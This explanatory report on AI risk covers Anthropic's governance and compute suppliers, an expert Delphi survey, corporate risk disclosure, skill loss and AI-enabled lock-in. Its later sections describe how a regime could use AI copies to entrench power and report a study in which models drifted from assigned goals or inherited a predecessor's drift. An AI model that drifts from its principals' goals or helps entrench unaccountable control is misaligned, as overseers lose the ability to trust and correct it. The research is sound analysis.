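Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its rules are unusually easy to inspect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that the company has five classes of stock, only one of which was on sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what each class can do:

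| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

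Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to win even if every other shareholder opposes them, but the trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will have more power than the founders once enough of them leave. He considers the trust a good body for governing a company but says it was not designed to judge AI safety.

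This arrangement deliberately concentrates control. Anthropic says it aims to balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity, and ordinary shareholders might well press harder for profit. The arrangement could prevent harm if the trustees and founders are wise, but customers and people whose jobs the company's models might replace have no vote.

The structure also provides little evidence about the risk of a deliberate seizure of power, which would depend more on who could secretly change or command the models than on who could win a shareholder vote.

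### Who owns the computers

AI companies often do not own the computers that run their chatbots. Anthropic pays SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data center, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion to build and equip. Anthropic's rent would add up to that amount in a little over ten months, though SpaceX also has to pay to run the site.

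Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX, whose Grok competes with Claude. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX can end the agreement early if it gives enough notice, and might need to take the computers back if compute became very scarce, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. But SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026), so ending a customer's agreement would be expensive.

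Other suppliers are part-owners too. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that when Anthropic went public, Google bought about $10 billion of its shares and the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Google also supplies Anthropic with infrastructure and competes with it through Gemini. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it. Counting chatbot brands therefore overstates how independent the suppliers are. Market share would also be a poor measure of independence, since two rivals with half the market each might still fail together if they rented the same building.

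These arrangements exist because the cost of entry is so high. Developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and serving it to millions of customers costs far more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A newcomer would need less at first, because the commitments cover years of expected growth. But even the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales would pay for only about nine sites like Colossus 1.

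High costs have not ended competition. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company. He thinks one reason was that customers for a while found its models less useful than those of OpenAI and others. Companies with money to spend can evidently still change supplier, but it is harder for a new supplier to enter the market.

### Cheaper models and open weights

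Prices are falling, however, and small firms could soon afford what only large ones can buy now. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two.

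Falling prices can spread the benefits of AI, but they can also deepen dependence on it. A firm that pays 8 cents for a task does not control the service, and the supplier can still withdraw it. Losing the service may do the firm more harm, because it will probably hand over more tasks at that price.

Open-weight models do more to spread control. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't switch off those copies, and they keep working if it goes bankrupt, changes its terms or has an outage. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. That lag may not matter for processing insurance claims, but an army or a bank in competition with others may feel that it can't accept it.

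A hospital that runs an open-weight model in a rented data centre no longer depends on the model's developer, but it still depends on the data centre's owner. It could buy its own machines, at least for a smaller model that handles its most urgent work. Although this would not keep doctors in practice at the work the model does, it would give the hospital a fallback in an outage and a stronger position when its main supplier next raised the price.

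## What experts expect and which risks they rank highest

Today's outages and contracts involve systems that do a small part of the world's work, so researchers often ask experts what more capable systems might do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent attempt, compares concentrated power, lost autonomy and security weaknesses on one scale.

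### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, which asks experts the same questions several times and shows them each other's anonymous answers in between. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the 272 nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Only 4% of all participants worked for leading AI companies, and 79% were from Europe or North America.

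The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw the earlier ratings and comments and could change their own answers. About four in five completed all three rounds.

The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Severe" could mean an authoritarian takeover or a loss of between $100 million and $10 billion. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

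This method gives both an average severity and the probability of each severity level. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between AI developers the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the capabilities and 16.6% for the races.

### Concentrated power ranks above security, and lost autonomy below it

Power centralisation, which includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, had an average severity of 3.47. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra measures. A companion study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, lists the panel's estimates of severe or catastrophic harm for 23 of the risks. These are the ones closest to dependence, skill loss, concentration of control and machine learning security:

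| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Rank out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 49.6% | 5 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 46.9% | 8 |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 103 | 44.3% | 10 |
| Loss of privacy | 106 | 44.0% | 11 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 51 | 37.3% | 15 |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | 36.4% | 16 |
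| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 35.0% | 19 |

The gap of about five points between power centralisation and security is too small to mean much. Different but overlapping groups of experts rated the two risks, and the margin of error for the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation runs from 12% to 25%. The lower ratings for lost agency and overreliance are more interesting, but the survey was poorly suited to measuring either.

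One reason is that the experts estimated harm by 2030, and a generation of doctors who had never worked without AI would take much longer to appear. One panellist chose loss of agency as a top concern because the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within five years, even if the outcomes themselves came later. An estimate of harm by 2030 would leave out those later outcomes.

The scale of harm is another problem. Its ten categories include deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none covers what people can still do unaided. A data breach fits the scale easily, but an expert who feared that accountants would forget how to prepare tax returns would have to express that harm through another category, such as deaths or financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security than for gradual social change.

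The money thresholds also make some harms look worse than they are. A loss of $100 million counts as severe, though it is just over one cent for each person alive. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the total would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

### What might reduce the risks, and who should act

The experts also rated a future in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 18% to 11% for power centralisation and from about 17% to 7% for competitive races. One panellist called power centralisation "stubbornly persistent" because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The survey didn't specify the efforts, so one expert may have imagined safety tests and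 another the break-up of large companies.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at an average of 4.7 for security vulnerabilities and 4.2 for power centralisation. They rated companies that supply computing infrastructure at 4.4 and 3.5. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in a model cannot fix problems caused by market structure, which they think call for competition policy and labour protections. Their argument supports treating concentration of control differently from a security weakness, but it is an interpretation that the survey did not test.

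### How far the experts agree

The study formally tested for consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not on how severe the harm would be. Experts agreed, for example, that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as power centralisation and misaligned AI, which, unlike cybercrime, have no historical record of losses to compare with.

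The whole panel also chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. That is almost twice the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had chosen three at random. Overreliance came eighth on this list but twentieth by average severity. The rankings may differ because experts counted harms that the severity scale omits, or because they worried more about risks outside their own field.

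### What large companies disclose

Experts may worry about a risk that companies hardly mention. In *Unmitigated?*, published in October 2026, Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and people checked the results. A passage counted even if it described no response to the risk. The investment company Blackstone, for instance, warned that someone might type confidential information into an AI application and expose it to competitors.

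Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | 13 general-purpose AI developers among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 69% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | 69% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2.4% | 69% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 23% |
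| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% | 8% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The largest companies write more about security and privacy than about dependence or concentration. The difference is clearest among AI developers. Among the largest 1,000 companies, so few mention security weaknesses or overreliance that the margins of error for the two overlap.

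The high figure for devaluation of human creativity may not be a real exception, because the researchers' search terms for that category included copyright, intellectual property and rights to training data. Many of these companies may have been worried about lawsuits rather than about people losing their skills or bargaining power.

Companies have a financial reason to disclose some risks and not others. A bank's investors could lose money if attackers fooled its AI, but the public would suffer most of the harm if a few companies came to control most AI. A company that might become one of those few has little reason to describe its success as a danger. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

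A company may address a risk without mentioning it in its annual report. For example, an insurer might regularly test how well its staff work without AI but not report it. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers chose it in December 2025.

News coverage shows a partly similar pattern. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk into recurring topics. Privacy and security were prominent enough to track daily, as was a broad group covering jobs, inequality and the environment, but overreliance and loss of agency were not. Share prices responded reliably only to the news Shen grouped under misinformation, so wide coverage of security did not mean that investors demanded a reward for bearing that risk.

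### When AI could do most work

The Delphi study covered harm by 2030, but the risks from AI that can do most human work depend on when such AI arrives. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

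These dates are for a different milestone from labour-replacing AI. The milestone leaves out physical work and doesn't require the AI to be affordable, which makes it easier to reach. But it requires AI to beat excellent professionals in *every* office occupation, which makes it much harder.

Suppose there are 100 office occupations, and AI has a 95% chance of mastering each by 2035. On average it would master 95 of them. If the chances were independent, the probability of mastering all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Progress in one occupation usually helps in others, so the real probability would be higher. Even so, someone could expect AI to do most office work in the 2030s but all of it only by 2050.

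The panel answered in April and May 2026, and AI has advanced since. In September an OpenAI model solved the last unsolved problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

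Panellists might now give earlier dates, but it is hard to guess how much earlier. The milestone includes the work of head teachers, and a head teacher's decision about a struggling pupil is much harder to check than a proof. Google DeepMind's finding in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress is another reason for caution.

### Why experts disagree

Experts could disagree because they believe different facts, expect different consequences or want different things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists rarely differed over current facts. On extinction and jobs, they differed mostly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. On human relationships, they differed more over values and definitions, such as whether comfort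 from an artificial companion counts as real connection.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would go to a few people, whether displaced workers would find new work without government help, and whether a change that benefits people on average justifies intervention. Evidence could eventually settle the first two questions, but not the last.

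Many people who seemed to disagree weren't contradicting each other. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, 82% of the pairs about extinction were incompatible, but only 37% of those about jobs were. For example, someone who says that AI will create new occupations and someone who says that it will hurt today's translators could both be right.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to fill in unstated premises in about three-quarters of the arguments. But a survey by Anthropic fits the same pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reported that 91% of Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

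### Why agreement is weak evidence

The beliefs experts report in a survey are good evidence about the world if those experts have practiced making similar predictions and finding out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has seen AI take over most human work, so no expert has had practice predicting what happens afterward.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If σ is the typical error of one expert, n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

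σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each of 80 experts is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only about 2 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, their average is typically wrong by about 10 points, which is about as accurate as the average of four independent experts, and asking 8,000 experts would barely reduce the error.

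AI risk experts read many of the same papers, and people who are worried about AI are more likely to enter the field and answer surveys about it. A Delphi study shows experts each other's answers, which lets them correct misunderstandings but may also make their answers more alike. The published margins of error cover chance differences between experts but not mistakes they all share.

Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, an 18% chance is consistent with a 2% chance, though a government might respond very differently to the two.

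Rankings can be more reliable than the percentages, because the order of the risks would stay the same if every expert doubled every probability. But the ranking of security above dependence has weaknesses, because different experts rated each risk and the scale suits security better. A fairer comparison would ask the same people about both risks, look 20 or 30 years ahead, and measure how well people could manage if they lost the AI.

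## How the risks change over decades

Most of the damage from lost skill or concentrated control would come long after 2030, the date in the Delphi survey. A developer can fix a security flaw within days of an attacker finding it. But a profession that stops training newcomers may look healthy for ten years and then need several decades to recover.

### How fast each risk builds, and what reversing it takes

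The times in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured most of them.

| Risk | How fast it builds | When people notice | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that allows prompt injection | At once | Often soon after an attack | Days or weeks, though some fixes fail |
| Data leak | At once | Days to years later | Nobody can recall the data |
| Skill gone rusty | Months | At the next outage or test without AI | Probably weeks or months of practice |
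| Skill that newcomers never learn | 10 to 35 years | When experienced people retire | Decades |
| Dependence | Months to years | When the service stops | Months to change supplier, years to bring back human staff |
| Concentration of control | Years | Early in market figures, later in politics | New laws, or years of building competitors |
| Lock-in | Years to decades | Perhaps only when it is too late | Very hard by definition |

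Some security failures can cause harm that lasts long after the flaw is fixed. A hospital may need only an afternoon to close the hole that exposed its patients' records, but it can't get the copies back, and patients can't change their diagnoses as they would a stolen password. Someone who steals a model can likewise keep running it for years.

People who lose a skill usually relearn it faster than they first learned it, and the Norwegian colonoscopy study is consistent with this. But this doesn't help people who never had the skill.

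Ownership can also change fairly quickly, as it did when oil-producing governments took over their oil industries. They could do this because they had their own officials, courts and soldiers. A government that relied on AI companies for that work would find it much harder to confront them. Similarly, a firm can leave its only AI supplier more easily if some of its staff can still do the work.

### Why the savings come first

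*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a firm can lose skill without noticing. AI produces convincing work, and managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside suppliers. The remaining staff have more to check, people leave with knowledge they never wrote down, and fewer juniors learn the job. If enough firms do this, the economy becomes fragile.

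The savings from a hiring freeze appear in the next quarter's accounts, so managers get credit for them. Five years later, the firm may have nobody who can repair an important system, but managers rarely get blamed because by then it is hard to trace the problem to one decision.

People can misjudge how AI affects their work even over a few hours. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. They were working on large projects they knew well, with tools far weaker than today's, so the figure is out of date. The misjudgement is still worrying, because a gradual loss of skill is much harder to notice than slower work over a few hours.

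Rohde's historical comparison is COBOL, an old programming language that US federal agencies still use in vital systems. Too few people now know it, which makes those systems riskier and more expensive to replace. But the agencies have kept the systems going for decades, so COBOL is better evidence of rising costs than of collapse. AI that could reliably read and rewrite old code would also ease the shortage of COBOL programmers.

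Rohde accepts that AI often helps well-run teams that keep human review, and thinks problems start when firms treat those gains as a reason to cut staff and training. The paper makes this order of events plausible, but it combines other people's findings and has no new data on how often this happens or how long the damage takes to appear.

### An invented profession that stops recruiting

Suppose a country has 3,500 structural engineers, who each work for 35 years. Their ages are evenly spread, so 100 retire and 100 join every year. Then AI takes over the junior work and firms stop recruiting.

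| Years without recruits | Engineers left | Experience of the newest engineer | Average experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | None | 17.5 years |
| 10 | 2,500 | 10 years | 22.5 years |
| 20 | 1,500 | 20 years | 27.5 years |
| 30 | 500 | 30 years | 32.5 years |
| 35 | 0 | – | – |

After ten years, the country has lost 10/35 of its engineers, or about 29%. Everyone who remains has at least ten years' experience, and average experience has risen, so a manager might think the profession was stronger than ever. After 35 years, no engineers are left to teach new ones.

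Suppose firms start recruiting again after ten years, at the old rate of 100 a year. Because 100 engineers also retire each year, the total stays at 2,500 for the next 25 years. It takes 35 years from the restart to return to 3,500. Ten years after the restart, nobody has between 10 and 20 years' experience, which is when many engineers would normally be running projects.

A restart after 30 years would be much more precarious. If training takes four years and each engineer can supervise two trainees, at most 200 people could finish before the last teachers retire. Those 200 could then train others, and the profession could be back to full size about 16 years after the restart. But no engineer would have more than 16 years' experience, and most of the teachers would have been beginners a few years earlier.

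The country might manage without engineers as long as AI did their work well and remained available, but it would need them if the AI failed, if somebody had to check a disputed design, or if people wanted to build in a way the AI's owner did not support.

### Records, AI teachers and training posts

Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* why any manuals, drawings and recordings the engineers left would help only partly. Much of an expert's skill is tacit, meaning she can't fully put it into words, and people need some of that skill to interpret written instructions. A newcomer can read in a manual that she should look for unusual cracks, but she may need to see many ordinary ones beside an expert before she can recognize an unusual one.

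An AI that could do the engineers' work could also do more than manuals to teach it. It could set practice cases, watch a student's attempts and correct them. This would protect the country if it later wanted human engineers to check the AI, but much less if the AI was withdrawn, because the country would lose the AI teacher too. To prepare for a withdrawal, the country would need to train people in advance or keep its own copy of the system.

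Keeping a few training posts would make a large difference. If firms kept recruiting 20 engineers a year instead of none, the country would still have 700 after 35 years, ranging from new to highly experienced. They could supervise 1,400 trainees at a time, or about 350 new ones a year. The profession could return to 3,500 people, including trainees, in about nine years. Rohde suggests that firms maintain or increase junior hiring in teams that use AI heavily, and that governments favour suppliers that still train people.

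It matters who trains novices, as well as how many junior jobs there are. In Ide's model, people spend one period of their lives as novices and the next as experts, and each novice ends up as skilled as the expert she worked with. The best experts each train several novices at once. When machines take over some junior tasks, these experts need fewer novices, so some novices work with weaker experts instead. Output rises immediately, but skill spreads more slowly and later growth can slow, even if the number of junior jobs stays the same.

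For example, suppose 40 novices work for experts with a skill of 10, and 20 work for experts with a skill of 5. The next generation's average skill will be 8.3. If automation moves 20 novices from the better experts to the weaker ones, the average will be 6.7, or 20% lower, although all 60 novices still have jobs.

The novices would pay to stay with the better experts, but their wages can't fall below zero, and they can't borrow much because a lender can't seize a skill if they default. Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better, but so far there is little direct evidence about which experts novices work with.

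### The argument for lock-in

People can rebuild lost skills, however slowly, as long as they are free to do so, but lock-in would remove that freedom. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values exactly, and that institutions run by AI could then pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

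Past regimes ended because rulers died and their heirs wanted something else, officials bent the rules, soldiers changed sides, new inventions upset the economy, or foreign armies invaded. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how a government that dominated the world might avoid most of these threats. It would train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, and build police and military robots that obeyed it. It would store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single disaster could destroy it.

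It would also periodically reload the original AI to check that newer systems still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a similar way to keep a workforce loyal. A regime could save a snapshot of a loyal model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies. A human officer may come to doubt the regime after 20 years, but each copy would be replaced before then. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator if two countries built their automated armies to obey a treaty, which might bind them even after both had come to regret it.

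A government would not need all these tools at the start. If it could secure its position for 10 years, it might use that time to prepare for the next 20, and then use those 20 to prepare for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and halves again in each later period. The government would then have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10% in every period, it would almost certainly lose power eventually.

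The argument therefore depends on the risk of collapse continuing to shrink. A regime with a constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has come close to that. But people alive today would care just as much about a regime that lasted only 200 years, which would be far easier to achieve.

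### Rivals, drift, error and revolt

Rivals have ended many regimes, so MacAskill's clearest case assumes that one power dominates the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a small lead could become that large if growth speeds up. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same ratio. But if each economy follows the curve e^(t²) and one is a single unit of time ahead, the leader is about 20 times as rich as its rival when the rival reaches t = 1, and about 150 times as rich when the rival reaches t = 2.

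This example leaves out copying. A rival that can copy a technology, for instance by using an open-weight model, doesn't have to repeat every step, so several powers might survive together. Lock-in could still happen inside each country, or between countries if defence became so much easier than attack that no border ever moved.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and yet change their values greatly. Software can also last forever, but in practice it "rots" and programmers keep changing it. Reloading the original AI is meant to solve this, since the stored copy stays the same.

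Researchers have started to test whether AI systems keep to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to favour the environment instead. All the models except an older, weaker one kept almost perfectly to the goal for 30 steps. When the other models took over from the older one after it had drifted, several continued its mistakes, and some worked out the correct goal but failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

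An AI government would constantly hand over work in this way, so inherited drift could be a serious weakness. But this evidence comes from 2025 models in short simulations, and later models may do better. A fresh copy of the original AI might also avoid the problem if it didn't have to rely on its predecessors' records.

An AI enforcing a constitution would still have to judge a changing world, and one trained in 2040 might not understand the technology or politics of 2140. Its aims may shift if its owners update it, but it may enforce the constitution absurdly if they don't. Someone would have to decide which changes were sensible and which were drift, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no general standard for telling the two apart.

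Errors could also bring down a regime, although better forecasting would help it avoid floods, epidemics and bad plans. A rebel who found an input that fooled one police robot might be able to fool every copy of it. Better machine learning security would prevent this, so the same work that protects a hospital's patients could make an oppressive government harder to remove.

A revolt would be most likely to succeed early, while the regime still needed people. MacAskill suggests that a regime might later be able to design new generations who approved of it. Under the theory, leaders could still fall out with one another or choose to give up power, but they would have little reason to take the risk.

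Together, these objections make a lock-in of millions of years look speculative. Even Holden Karnofsky, who used the idea to argue for the importance of this century, called his coverage of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. The objections do much less to rule out a regime that lasts for several generations, because it would only have to hold off rivals and drift for that long.

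### Acting early or waiting for evidence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some preparations must begin before the danger is obvious. Treaties and training take years, and better AI may not speed them up much. Some agreements may also be possible only while nobody knows who will win the AI race. For example, a country might now prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting them all, but it would have no reason to share once it had won.

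The argument for acting now applies to problems that arrive before AI can help, or that people can address only for a limited time. It does not apply to every problem. Searching for new drugs by hand, for instance, makes less sense if AI will soon do it far faster.

Waiting also has advantages. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, governments that act slowly may leave citizens exposed to harm, but those that act without enough technical understanding may design their policies badly. If a government required firms to train thousands of engineers and AI then did the job safely for 50 years, many young people would have spent years learning a trade they never practised.

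Hanson worries that early action to keep the world's values from being frozen could end up freezing them. MacAskill has supported limits on how far one country or set of values can dominate, and accepts that this paradoxically means locking in some institutions. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might itself freeze the world's values. He expects values to converge faster under such a power than under open competition.

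His objection is strong against a world regulator, which might be impossible to abolish, but weak against a hospital that practises working without AI once a month, or a profession that keeps a fifth of its training posts. People can stop those measures if they turn out to be unnecessary. So the case for acting before the evidence is available depends more on how easily people could undo the response than on how frightening the risk is.

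People can also agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, no single one will seem like the moment to respond. They suggest a clear trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. The trigger would need a precise definition, since OpenAI's figure of 46% is close to half but doesn't measure a researcher's whole job.

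A good trigger for acting on lost skill would be a drop in training rather than a shortage of engineers. In the invented profession, 29% of engineers normally have less than ten years' experience. If firms had agreed to resume hiring when that share fell below 15%, they would have resumed in the sixth year, when about 2,900 engineers were still available to teach.
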